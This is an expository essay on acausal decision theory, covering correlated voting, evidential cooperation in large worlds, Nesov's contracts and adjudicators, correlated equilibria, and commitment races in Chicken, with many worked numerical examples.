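| none | 0 | 101 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 50 | 51 |
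| 1 percentage point | 100 | 1 |
| 1.2 percentage points | 120 | −19 |

If her choice is equally correlated with those of both sides, the other votes cancel out, and EDT gives the same answer as CDT. If she resembles her opponents more than her allies, then under EDT she should stay at home even if voting takes no time or effort. One argument for equal correlation is that deciding whether a trip to the polls is worthwhile has little to do with party. An argument for a stronger correlation with her allies is that people who share political opinions tend to share habits of thought. The calculation depends on the difference between these two small correlations, and she has no good way to measure either.

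Even perfectly correlated voters might not all turn out. Suppose 52% of ten million people favour one candidate, and each person votes with 1% probability. About 100,000 people vote, and the favourite leads by about 4,000 votes, give or take a few hundred. The result is almost certain to be the same as if everybody had voted, with a hundredth of the effort.

The multiplier also applies to mistakes. *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* describes how its Swedish writer had never voted in a parliamentary election, believing that no private citizen can foresee the effects of rival programmes well enough to choose responsibly, until an argument from correlation changed the writer's mind. But people who think alike probably make similar mistakes, so correlation should make the worry about choosing badly more serious.

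### Whether people already coordinate this way

People often say they vote because democracy would collapse if everybody stayed home. Jermyn, in *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, takes this to be acausal reasoning in everyday words. The voter sees that her choice is linked to the choices of people like her, and picks the option that is best if they all pick it. Jermyn explains recycling the same way, since one household's recycling makes no noticeable difference. Dieters do something similar with their future selves, because giving in today is evidence that they will give in tomorrow. According to *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, people whose choices are linked like this need to share only the part of their thinking that makes the decision.

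Almost nobody voluntarily pays extra tax, though the argument seems to apply there too. Jermyn guesses that because hardly anyone pays, people cannot think of a large group whose choice might be linked to theirs. This doesn't quite follow, because people who all refuse may still be very alike, and their past refusals don't show what the others would do if one person's reasoning came out differently. One reader suggested that extra votes give more power to people like the voter, while extra tax goes into a shared budget. Another gave the simpler explanation that voting is normal and paying extra tax is not.

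The main objection to Jermyn's claim is that most people who vote do so because they think of themselves as voters, and would vote whatever anyone told them about correlation. One critic compared them to rocks with "vote" painted on them. On this view, people add the remark about democracy collapsing afterwards, as a justification. People who make it talk about "everyone" rather than the narrower group whose choices might be linked to their own, and they don't estimate what others would do if they themselves stayed at home.

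Other readers pointed to ordinary causes. Turnout figures are public, so a high turnout can encourage people to vote next time. The reply was that a single vote barely changes the published figure, and that most people don't know how much their town recycles.

The objection from habit seems right about most voters. Habitual voters will vote whatever an undecided voter concludes, so she learns nothing about them from her own reasoning. A norm that citizens vote may coordinate them without any of them estimating a correlation. When deciding whether to vote, an FDT agent would count only people whose choice depends on the same reasoning as its own. One of Jermyn's readers, a New Zealander, thought more than 30% of the potential supporters of a small party called TOP might be such people. In most electorates the share is probably much lower. Neal, who favours the causal answer about voting, would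 not count even the people who do reason alike.

In principle, a single voter's choice could be strong evidence about a whole election. *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting* describes a hypothetical case in which forecasters identify one American as the perfect bellwether, whose decision to vote or stay home indicates the winner with 99% reliability. Under CDT, the bellwether should still consider only the effect of their one vote. Under EDT, they should vote, unless they know something about themselves that already accounts for the forecast.

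### Cooperation with civilisations nobody can reach

Weak correlations between agents' decisions matter more when there are more agents, and most agents in existence may be ones we will never meet. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that we may have reason to help them anyway, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D gives the player $5. If everyone answers D they get $5 each, and if everyone answers C they get $38 each. Suppose a player thinks each of the others is more likely to answer C, by a probability b, if she answers C than if she answers D. By answering C, she gives up $5 but expects to receive 19 ×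 $2 × b = $38b more from the others, so she expects to come out ahead if b exceeds about 13%. With 2,000 players, the threshold would fall to about 0.13%.

The second premise, from physics, is that there may be a vast number of civilisations that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Space may extend far beyond the region we can observe, and on some accounts of quantum mechanics the world continually splits into branches. The argument needs only a very large number of agents, some of whom think about such problems the way we do. It does not require space to be infinite, which no measurement is precise enough to prove.

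Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, someone who cares about art lives in a world that already has plenty of it, and could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little. If each serves the other's values, both gain much more than they give up. They cannot make an agreement, but if they reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

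In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that an agent may have reason to help another even if it is certain that the other can do nothing in return. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. All three face the same question, whether to give up a little to help a stranger. If they reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A. None of them needs to check what the others did, but each gains only if it cares about what happens in places it will never see.

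### What the agent has to estimate

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns this idea into a game with n players in separate parts of the universe. Each player has a type, which covers both its values and what it is able to do. Provided that the players' contributions simply add up, a player of type t expects

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

Here u(t′, t) is how much a player of type t′ does for the values of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability a player of type t assigns to any given other player being of type t′. The first term is what the player does for its own values. The sum runs over all types, including its own.

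One of Treutlein's examples has two equally common types of player. A selfish act is worth 3 to the player's own type and nothing to the other, while a cooperative act is worth 2 to each. If everyone acts alike and there is one other player, acting selfishly has the higher expected value, at 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 compared with 2 + 2 = 4 for cooperating. With ten other players, cooperating is better, at 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 compared with 3 + 10 × 0.5 × 3 = 18.

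In a very large population, the player's own contribution hardly matters. The player benefits from cooperating if it gains more from the other type's cooperation than it loses when its own type compromises. In this example, it gains 2 from each cooperator of the other type and loses 1 from each cooperator of its own type, so cooperating is better if more than a third of the other players are of the other type.

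Treutlein shows that doubts about whether others reason similarly have the same effect as changes in these probabilities. Suppose the two types are equally common, but a player's choice is linked to 80% of the players who share its values and only 20% of those who don't. Its expected gain per player is 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 and its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so it should act selfishly. Halving both percentages would not change the answer. In a large enough population, the decision depends on how strongly an agent is linked to strangers with different values relative to strangers who share its own. Supporters of ECL disagree about that ratio.

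Cooperation also requires that agents differ in what they can do efficiently. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. A unit spent on Alice's values is always worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns, with x units spent in one world worth √(2x) to him. If both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If Alice instead spends 1 unit on Bob's values and he spends 1.5 on hers, she gets 10.5 and he gets about 4.06. Alice's world has a comparative advantage in serving Bob's values because nobody there has spent anything on them yet.

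The gain shrinks when agents expect others to share their values. The table uses Treutlein's formulas for two types with equal resources to show the gain over acting selfishly in two cases. In the first, value grows with the square root of resources. In the second, value grows with the logarithm of resources, and each player has a billion units.

| Chance that another player has the other type's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
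|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, halving the chance cuts the gain to about an eighth. There are fewer partners, and each has less reason to help. Logarithmic returns diminish so quickly that even a small share of another world's resources is valuable.

The players must also choose the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein proves that they reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everybody's values, but this does not determine the weights. A natural choice is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without cooperating. However, some players may do better in a smaller group. In an example with three players, this solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, while the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with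 each other.

Research on these problems continues on a small scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists work up to 2025 in its *Overview* of the subject but does not currently treat ECL as a research priority.

### Two parties, two estimates

Treutlein's players all start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned about their own type. Treutlein warns that the analysis might fail completely without this assumption. Martín Soto has argued that there may be no correct estimate of the correlation for agents to share.

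Suppose Alice and Bob play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the other player will cooperate too is above one half. Alice puts that chance at 70% and Bob puts it at 30%, so Alice cooperates and gets 0, while Bob defects and gets 3. Their estimates may differ even though both have studied the same facts about each other.

Alice and Bob could settle most disagreements by waiting to see who was right. If they disagree about what a program will output, they can run it. But they can't check Bob's estimate of what Alice would have done if he had cooperated, because he didn't cooperate. An agent can only test its prediction about the option it actually takes. Two agents can therefore become equally good at predicting everything that happens and still disagree about the options nobody takes. Their predictions about those options depend on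 the habits of thought each has picked up from other problems.

The error can also last. Suppose Alice considers binding herself to a cooperative rule, but her experience with other programs suggests that Bob would react badly, so she drops the idea. Bob expected her to adopt the rule and would have welcomed it, but he learns only that she didn't. Neither finds out that her prediction was wrong, and the same thing can happen every time they meet. A subjective embedded equilibrium allows the same failure, since an agent may never test a false belief about an act it avoids.

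The most promising reply is that capable agents will converge on the same methods. If a small set of methods is best for predicting how programs behave, every capable agent will find them and use them to reason about untaken options too. Soto is mildly optimistic and puts the chance that superintelligent agents fail to coordinate because they have not converged at 20%, assuming coordination is all they want. The worry is that the number of untaken options grows much faster than the number of results an agent can learn from. Convergence is also more plausible for near-copies than for civilisations with separate histories.

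Talking can help people coordinate, though less than one might expect. If Alice says "if you say 'coconut', I will cooperate", Bob still has to judge whether a program that produces this sentence would cooperate if he said the word. Humans can make this judgment because they learned language together and have similar brains. Distant civilisations cannot talk to each other, so talking does not solve the problem for ECL.

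Agents that read each other's code could adopt a rule like FairBot's and rely on a proof instead of an estimate. But an agent that doesn't already follow such a rule must first judge what would happen if it adopted one, which again means judging an option it hasn't taken. Alice and Bob could get the missing evidence by occasionally cooperating at random, though this might upset arrangements that already work. Random cooperation wouldn't help with strangers whose response nobody will ever observe.

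A voter's estimate of how many other votes accompany her own depends on which group she compares herself with. If she considers 10,000 people who share her politics, and each is one percentage point more likely to vote if she does, she expects 100 additional votes. If she considers only 50 people who would weigh this argument, and each is 40 points more likely to vote if she does, she expects 20. She can't determine from past turnout which group is the right one.

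### When further thought weakens the link

Thinking about the correlation can also change it. A voter who starts with the same vague doubts as 10,000 others may be a fairly typical member of that group. After a month of reading decision theory, she decides based on arguments that few of them have seen, so her choice is weaker evidence about theirs. Learning about the others has the same effect. If she hears in the evening that 9,000 of the 10,000 have already voted or left town, her choice is evidence about only the remaining 1,000, and she should expect 10 further votes instead of 100.

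In ECL, a very well-informed civilisation may be a poor partner. If it already knew what we would do, its own choice would give it no evidence about ours, so it would have no evidential reason to help us. Treutlein adds that agents cannot first work out how the others would respond and then choose, because each one's response depends on how it expects the others to reason. An agent is therefore already making choices while it forms its beliefs. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, gave this as one reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

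Supporters of ECL suggest that an agent commit early to a general policy of benefiting other cooperators, before it learns too much about them. This could preserve the link, but as in Demski's policy selection, the agent would fix its policy when it knows least. It would have to choose its partners and its compromise while only guessing at what distant agents value.

### Uncertainty about size and sign

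Small influence is not a problem in itself. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of influencing each of a million others. If those chances are independent, it will almost certainly influence about a thousand of them. If they all depend on a single fact, such as whether EDT is the right theory, there is a 0.1% chance that it influences everyone, and otherwise it influences no one. The expected number is the same, but in the second case the agent has to bet on something it thinks is almost certainly false.

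Some people would accept that bet because much more is at stake if the influence is real, but the potential harm is multiplied too. Suppose an act has an ordinary benefit of 10²⁰ units. The agent gives a 10% chance to acausal influence being real, and in that case it can say only that the act's expected value is between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. The overall expected value is therefore between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. The ordinary benefit is too small to matter, and the agent can't tell whether the act is good or bad.

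Supporters answer that ignoring distant effects doesn't make them go away. If the influence is real, someone working to improve farm conditions also influences strangers across the universe in ways she cannot foresee. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the problem is unique to ECL, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to do. A voter is in a better position because she knows which vote helps her side, whereas a civilisation trying to help strangers has to guess what they would count as help.

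## Two agents that follow the same small computation

Voters and distant civilisations find it hard to estimate their influence because each has to guess how strangers think. Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, argues that agents can coordinate without predicting each other in any detail. In the usual account, agents P and Q model each other. Nesov suggests that both should instead follow a much simpler computation, R, which can be small enough for both to run in full even if P and Q are far too large to model each other.

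Suppose two polar expeditions have lost contact while crossing the same ice in opposite directions. Both will pass the same two depots, each holding 60 boxes of food. The northern party reaches one depot first and the southern party reaches the other first, so each captain must decide how much to leave for the other party. Neither captain knows the other's character, but both know the rule "divide each depot in proportion to the number of people". The northern party has six members and the southern party has four, so the northern captain takes 36 boxes from her first depot and leaves 24, while the southern captain takes 24 from his and leaves 36.

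Nesov calls a computation like this a contract when several agents each yield it some influence over what they do. If the computation is itself an agent that reasons about its situation, he calls it an adjudicator. Coordination through an adjudicator works as follows:

1. P and Q each arrive at R, either by agreement or by thinking separately.
2. Each gives R control over one aspect of its behaviour before knowing what R will output. P and Q may examine what kind of computation R is, but they do not wait to see whether they like its answer.
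3. R considers all the places where an agent may be following it and chooses one policy for all of them.
4. P looks up its own situation in that policy and acts accordingly, and Q does the same.

R therefore makes one choice that takes effect in two places, so it needs something like FDT to make sense of its position. On this account, R coordinates acausally, and P and Q merely follow R. The numbered copies in Dai's game that choose a whole policy are a special case in which R is the person they both remember being.

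Nesov's everyday examples are laws, social norms, moral principles and deontological rules, which require or forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, as a rule against breaking promises does. Each governs a narrow part of life in the same way for many people, so two strangers who keep their promises can rely on each other even if they know little else about one another. But people teach these rules in public and punish those who break them, while R has to work without public teaching or punishment.

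### What both agents know

An FDT agent asks where its own decision procedure runs. Nesov thinks this question has no single right answer, because we can choose how much a procedure already knows and how much it takes as input. A procedure may never finish its calculations if it knows too little, but too much knowledge will make it differ from the other agent's procedure. The right amount depends on which agents are trying to coordinate.

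He would therefore start from the agents' common knowledge, meaning the facts that both know, that both know the other knows, and so on. An adjudicator is a decision procedure made from those facts, and it belongs to neither agent. Two agents will seldom have common knowledge of each other's entire procedures, but they can much more easily have some common knowledge.

Private knowledge can upset the expeditions' plan for sharing the boxes. Suppose the northern party has rescued two stranded sailors, and its captain enters eight people into the rule instead of six. She takes 40 boxes and leaves 20, four fewer than the southern party expected. A better rule would specify in advance what a party should do if it picks up survivors. Each captain could then use her private knowledge in the last step, to look up her own case, as each of Dai's copies uses its number.

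This also suggests another approach to Drescher's problem, in which an agent loses money by learning a weak predictor's forecast too early. Making a whole agent ignore a mathematical fact it has already worked out is awkward. Nesov proposes withholding the fact only from the small computation. R can choose a policy first and receive the fact afterwards as an observation.

He illustrates this with three agents. O knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, U does not know whether it is odd or even, and E is an imaginary agent that "knows" it is even. O might see no reason to bargain with E because E could not exist, but U has to take E seriously and O has reason to take U seriously, so O may keep to a contract that also serves E. If Omega had bet on that digit instead of tossing a coin, O would pay the $100. This extends updatelessness to mathematics fairly naturally, but someone still has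 to decide which facts R should lack.

### Why it does not matter who runs R

The sum of 23 and 17 is 40 no matter who adds them or why. Likewise, R's output on a given input depends only on R. The essay *far coordination* relies on the same fact, noting that "2+2" gives 4 on Earth and in Andromeda, today and in five billion years. If P and Q run the same computation on the same input, each knows the other's result without checking.

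In *canaletto's shortform*, canaletto doubts that Nesov's proposal helps. If a huge, inscrutable agent creates a small, understandable one and gives it some power, canaletto thinks the small agent's offers are as hard to judge as the large agent's own, because the small agent is still a product of the large one. Nesov replies that the large agent's reasons for running R determine whether R gets any influence, but not what R outputs.

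That is correct, but the large agent may still choose which computation to propose. A captain with heavy sledges might propose dividing the food by sledge weight. The other captain can discover the bias by working through the rule, but he can't learn that way whether she will act on the result.

### A donor and a predictor out of reach

To test the proposal, canaletto imagines a civilisation that is splitting into regions that can no longer affect each other. Omega lives in a region that split off before a certain donor was born. Omega will give $1,000,000 to charity if the donor burns $1,000, and $1,000 if the donor does not. The donor cares about charity everywhere. canaletto asks whether the donor should burn the money and, if so, what the contract is.

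A CDT agent would keep the money, because burning it cannot affect anything in Omega's region. An EDT agent would burn it if doing so were good enough evidence of the larger gift. Suppose Omega's gift depends on the donor's decision in the way described with probability c, and the donor would otherwise give the $1,000 to a local charity. Burning it gains c × $999,000 on average and costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile if c is above about 0.1%. An FDT agent would reach the same answer if c were the probability that Omega runs or models the agent's decision procedure.

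Nesov answers that the contract is the fact that Omega exists with this rule and the donor knows it. The donor can work out from this fact that burning the money is right. Omega can work out from the same fact that the donor will reach this conclusion, so it gives the million. The donor must decide to follow the reasoning from this fact before knowing where it will lead. If it led to keeping the money, the donor would keep it and Omega would give only $1,000.

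Nesov concedes that talk of contracts adds little in this case. Omega does all the predicting, so the donor and Omega do not need a go-between simpler than either of them. The case does show that the donor can coordinate with Omega without a detailed picture of Omega or its world.

But it assumes the knowledge that would be hardest to get. No signal from Omega's region can reach the donor, so in practice c would come from general reasoning about what sorts of agents exist. By the same reasoning, there might be an opposite predictor, like No-mega, that gives the million only if the donor keeps the money. If the donor considers both equally likely, burning $1,000 is a waste. canaletto suggests that the donor might rely on reputation, but the donor could learn of a reputation only through a signal.

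### What R can achieve and what a follower gains

The difficulty is greater when both sides have to give something up. In canaletto's basic case of acausal trade, each of two agents can use its resources to make 1 unit of what the other wants or half a unit of what it wants itself. If both serve each other, each gets 1 unit, and if both serve themselves, each gets half a unit. An agent that serves itself while the other serves it gets 1.5 units, and the other gets nothing. Doubling these figures gives the payoffs of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

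Nesov gives no numbers for such a case, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose R wants both agents to do well. Each agent independently obeys R with probability q and otherwise defects. If R outputs "defect", each gets 1. If R outputs "cooperate", an agent's own cooperation costs it 1 and the other's cooperation gives it 2, so on average each gets

1 + 2q − q = 1 + q.

R should therefore output "cooperate" whenever q is above zero, even if most agents will probably ignore it. But if one agent's obedience has no bearing on whether the other obeys, that agent gets an average of 2q if it obeys for certain and 1 + 2q if it defects for certain. It gains exactly 1 by disobeying, whatever q is.

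| Chance that the other agent obeys (q) | Average for each if both obey with probability q | An agent that always obeys | An agent that never obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

R's influence is thus distinct from an agent's reason to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a common view that the puzzle illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality. Each agent must decide for itself whether to follow R, whose output is a choice for the group.

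Obeying R could benefit P if the agents' decisions about whether to obey were linked. If Q matches P's switch from disobeying to obeying with probability b, P's expected gain from switching is 2b − 1. This is positive only when b exceeds one half, the same threshold as for players who know only how similar they are, so R does not make cooperation any easier in a single, simple game.

R can help more when the agents face a long series of decisions, each with some subtle way to take advantage of the other. If they have an independent 95% chance of handling each of 20 decisions compatibly, they have only a 36% chance of doing so for all 20. If both hand the whole series over to R, they need to make just one matching choice. One participant in these debates compared this to two people promising to follow the advice of a wise person they both trust. The promise covers tricks that neither had thought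 of, and it may be easier to guess whether somebody will follow the adviser than to guess how they will act at every step.

Obeying R could also benefit an agent if R's output could depend on how likely each agent is to obey. Suppose P obeys with probability 90% and Q with probability 20%. If R outputs "cooperate", P averages 1 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 and Q averages 2.6. R could instead output "cooperate" only if both agents obey with the same probability. If both obey with probability 90%, each averages 1.9. If Q lowered its probability to 20%, R would output "defect" and Q would get 1.

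Nesov seems to mean something like this when he says that an agent can control another through the incentives it creates for R. But the R that runs inside P cannot observe Q, so it must know Q's share from the start. If Q claims to obey fully and then defects, Q gets 3.

### Whether a huge, opaque agent will obey

That is canaletto's central question. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can check what contract the other proposed or what sort of representative it sent. Agents that cannot communicate can't check either, so one might spend resources on keeping the contract while the other ignores it.

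Nesov answers that it isn't the follower's job to find out who else obeys. R has to act the same way everywhere, so it can use information about obedience only if it has that information everywhere. A follower that tries to judge who is obeying should do so on R's behalf, setting aside its own private knowledge.

He adds that R needs to understand only a class of agents, not any particular giant, and sometimes needs to know only how many there are. An assurance contract, for instance, binds those who sign it only if enough others sign, as when people pledge money to a project that goes ahead only if it reaches its target. Or suppose a contribution takes 1 from the giver and gives 0.1 to every agent, including the giver. If N agents follow R and all of them contribute, each follower gains 0.1 × N − 1, so R should ask for contributions only if it expects more than ten followers. If R expects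 2% of a thousand agents to follow it, it should ask even if it doesn't know which 20 they are, and each of them will gain 1.

However, the other 980 agents gain 2 each and give up nothing. Nesov explained what R should do if it has followers, but canaletto asked why anyone should expect it to have any. In the two-player illustration, too, R can be right to output "cooperate" even though each agent would do better by disobeying.

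Nesov argues that an agent should decide in advance whether to follow R, without considering its own situation. An agent that already reasons updatelessly may accept this, and it can expect others who reason the same way to accept it too. For such agents, b may well be above one half. The argument gives an agent no reason to follow R if it judges each act by its effects or doubts that there are enough updateless agents.

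Another sceptic thought that contracts could help only agents who were already nice enough to start coordinating. Nesov replied that niceness is irrelevant. Contracts describe what coordination looks like once agents have established it, and a theory of coordination would have to explain how they should establish it. This distinction is reasonable, but the theory that would give the explanation canaletto wanted does not yet exist. canaletto found the whole approach too abstract and too detached from particular cases.

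canaletto's own suggestion is to examine large agents before they grow:

1. A small agent, simple enough for others to understand, commits itself to doing its part of a deal later.
2. A medium-sized agent works out that the small one has made this commitment, and does its own part.
3. The small agent grows until it can examine the medium-sized one. It confirms that the other did its part and then keeps its commitment.

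This gives the medium-sized agent some evidence about an agent that will later be too large to understand. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the commitment is to survive the growth. The small agent also has to commit when it knows little and may choose badly, so canaletto concludes that it should make few commitments.

Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about whether powerful AI systems could trust each other. One pointed out that people cooperate partly because they cannot do everything themselves and partly because they enjoy being liked. An AI system that can copy itself might not need partners or care what they think of it. Each system would then have to worry that the other would betray it as soon as it could. The reply was that such systems could learn about each other as they learn about anything else, and could also talk and set up incentives. That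 may be enough for systems that can meet, but it does not help agents that never will.

### Correlated equilibrium and mediators

Game theorists have studied shared instructions since the 1970s, and they usually require that obeying should pay for each player. In the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only her own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, whatever she hears, as long as the others obey. In symbols, for every instruction a and every alternative a′,

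E[u(a, others' acts) | a] ≥ E[u(a′, others' acts) | a],

where u is the player's payoff and each side is an average over what the others may have heard, given her own instruction. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, no instruction to cooperate meets this condition.

A contract like R works even for causal reasoners where the condition can hold. In Dai's game for two agents with different goals, both get nothing if they play the same letter. If they play different letters, the one that plays D gets 5 and the other gets 4.

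If they could both see the same coin, they could toss it to decide who plays D. For a related puzzle, Nesov suggested using a hash instead, a function that turns a text into a number that looks random but that anyone can recalculate. Each agent joins the two source codes in a fixed order and calculates the hash. If the number is even, the agent whose code comes first plays D, and if it is odd, the other does. Before calculating the hash, each agent expects 4.5.

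Neither agent has a reason to disobey if it expects the other to obey. An agent told to play C gets 4 if it does so and nothing if it plays D. Obeying can still be best when an agent has some doubt about the other. Suppose the other obeys with probability q and otherwise plays D. An agent told to play C should still obey, since the other will play D either way. An agent told to play D expects 5q from D and 4(1 − q) from C, so it should obey if q is above 4/9. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent told to cooperate does better by disobeying, whatever the value of q.

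Whoever wrote the agents might change unimportant details of their code to get a favourable hash. Nesov expects the result to stay roughly random, because both sides can do this and both prefer some agreement to none.

A mediator can act for players who let it, which can give it more power than a device that only gives instructions. Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both sign up, but defects for the one who signs up if the other refuses. Each player gets 2 if both sign up, and a player who refuses when the other signs up gets at most 1. Even a CDT agent will therefore sign up if it expects the other to, much as it would submit CliqueBot.

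| Arrangement | What makes a player comply | Result in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium | disobeying never pays if the others obey | 1 each |
| Mediator that acts for those who sign up | it defects if only one player signs | 2 each, if both expect the other to sign |
| Nesov's contract | a link between the agents' decisions to obey, or a commitment made in advance | 2 each, if both obey |

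The mediator succeeds because it can see who has signed, which R cannot do because it runs separately inside each agent. Players without a mediator they trust may be able to use a program on a shared computer network instead, an approach that *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* pursues. But these players must be connected to the same network, whereas Nesov's contracts are meant to work even for agents that have no contact.

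### Finding the same contract without talking

Agents that have met can choose a contract before they part. *far coordination* describes a civilisation that sends a colony to another star and wants the two to keep acting as one. Each could carry simulations of the other's leaders and consult them. But the real leaders would change over time, and the simulations would no longer match them. Running a simulation many times would average out random errors but not this drift. The essay therefore suggests reducing the leaders' values and methods to a constitution that both civilisations follow.

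If the two later lose all contact, neither can safely amend the constitution, because the other would not know about the change. Both may end up living under rules that no longer suit them. They also share any weakness in those rules, so a mistake that destroys one may destroy the other. These drawbacks are serious for a civilisation, but they would be minor for two agents whose shared contract covers one narrow matter.

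It is much harder to see how agents that have never met could settle on the same R. Nesov thinks they might find it among the simplest programs. If each starts with a prior that favours simple computations, both will find the same ones early. He compares this to how a neural network in training finds small circuits that match patterns in its data.

R must be simple enough for all the agents to find and run, but it must also reason about their possible situations in enough detail to be useful. There are about a thousand programs ten bits long and about a billion thirty bits long, so each extra detail makes two searches less likely to find the same program. An instruction to "cooperate" is easy to find, but a civilisation can't learn from it what a stranger would count as cooperation.

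Nesov notes that P and Q may not need to build the same small agent, as long as the two they build are designed to cooperate with each other. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs, but they can read each other's code. Agents without contact would each have to guess what the other had built.

The agents could also look for a Schelling point, an option that each chooses because it expects the other to choose it. The participant who proposed following a trusted adviser suggested that two agents who share a religion follow its central figure. Agents of different religions could follow the compromise that their two figures would have reached. But an agent that does whatever the Buddha would have wanted will sometimes serve the Buddha's values at the expense of its own. It may also find it harder to cooperate with copies of itself that never thought of consulting him.

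The same participant saw UDT as a special case in which two agents set aside information until neither knows which of the two it is. For two copies, the obvious stopping point is their last common ancestor. Agents without a common ancestor would have to agree on what to set aside and in what order, so they would again face the problem of finding the same contract.

People often coordinate without talking. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) discusses virtual bargaining, a theory that people often do this by simulating a negotiation. On this account, the contract could be an imagined negotiation. Two people who imagine it in roughly the same way will reach roughly the same agreement, even when no existing rule covers the situation. But they have usually grown up among people who bargain in similar ways,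 which two civilisations with separate histories have not.

### What a theory of contracts would need

Nobody has turned Nesov's proposal into a formal model. In his sketch, an agent commits to an equation, P = F(R), where F describes how P's behaviour depends on R, the adjudicator. R has to know something about F without observing it, so that the R inside Q can take the same information into account. Nesov does not explain how R would learn this, and nobody has proved what agents of this kind would do. For FairBot, by contrast, there is a proof of cooperation from stated assumptions.

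One commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argued that we can't be sure acausal trade is possible until somebody derives it from a decision theory that has no serious flaws. This seems too strong as an objection to contracts in general, since the hash contract needs no new decision theory. It is more convincing as an objection to contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

There is also no rule for how much influence an agent should yield. In the earlier illustration, if P yields a share s of its decisions to R, and Q does the same with probability b and otherwise yields nothing, P's expected gain is s × (2b − 1). P should therefore yield everything if b is above one half and nothing if it is below. This all-or-nothing advice is poor for an agent that is unsure whether R is any good.

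Nesov would have agents follow many contracts, each with a narrow scope to limit the harm it can do. But each contract also gives others another chance to exploit the agent. If an agent follows 1,000 contracts and each independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a trap, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The agent could examine each contract more carefully before accepting it, but it must not calculate the contract's output and then decide whether to obey. Nesov expects that following contracts before anyone has computed their results would also prevent commitment races, in which each agent gains by binding itself first.

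## Two updateless agents in a game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 0 each. If only one swerves, the driver who goes straight gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither swerves, they crash and get −10 each. Being the first to commit to going straight can decide the game, whereas nobody gains by being the first to commit to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

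Suppose a driver thinks the other will go straight with probability p. Going straight is then worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p,

and swerving is worth −p. These are equal when p is 0.1. In one equilibrium, therefore, each driver goes straight 10% of the time, they crash in 1% of games, and each averages −0.1. In the other two equilibria, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. Each driver prefers a different one of these.

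In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is known to defect gets 1, because the other player defects too, when mutual cooperation would have given them 2. In Chicken, a driver who is known to go straight gets 1, the best result in that game, because the other driver then does best by swerving.

Similarity helps the drivers in Chicken only when they are in the same position and can reach an equal outcome by acting alike. Exact copies can both swerve. If the other driver would make the same switch with probability b, a driver who switches from swerving to going straight gains 1 − 11b on average. Mutual swerving is therefore stable once b reaches 1/11, far below the one half that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. In most bargains, however, the two sides have different needs and different things to offer. They must agree on which of several good outcomes to aim for, and similarity is not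 enough to settle the choice between unequal ones.

### Committing before looking

Suppose an updateless agent chooses its policy before it models the other driver. It gives probability r to the other being a responder, which works out the agent's policy and does whatever is best against it. Otherwise, it expects the other to go straight regardless. A policy of always going straight is worth

r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−10) = 11r − 10.

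A policy of looking first and swerving if necessary is worth −1, because a responder that foresees it will go straight. Committing is therefore better if r is above 9/11, or about 82%. If r is 95%, committing is worth 0.45.

If both agents start with r at 95%, both commit and crash. Each calculates correctly but assumes the other is a different kind of agent from itself. An agent that expected to meet others who reason as it does would treat its own policy as evidence about theirs, and so would have much less reason to commit.

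Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that any agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get into this kind of race. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats regardless of how those threats arose. The first driver to throw away the steering wheel therefore wins, where "first" depends on what each driver knows rather than on clock time. An agent loses if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own.

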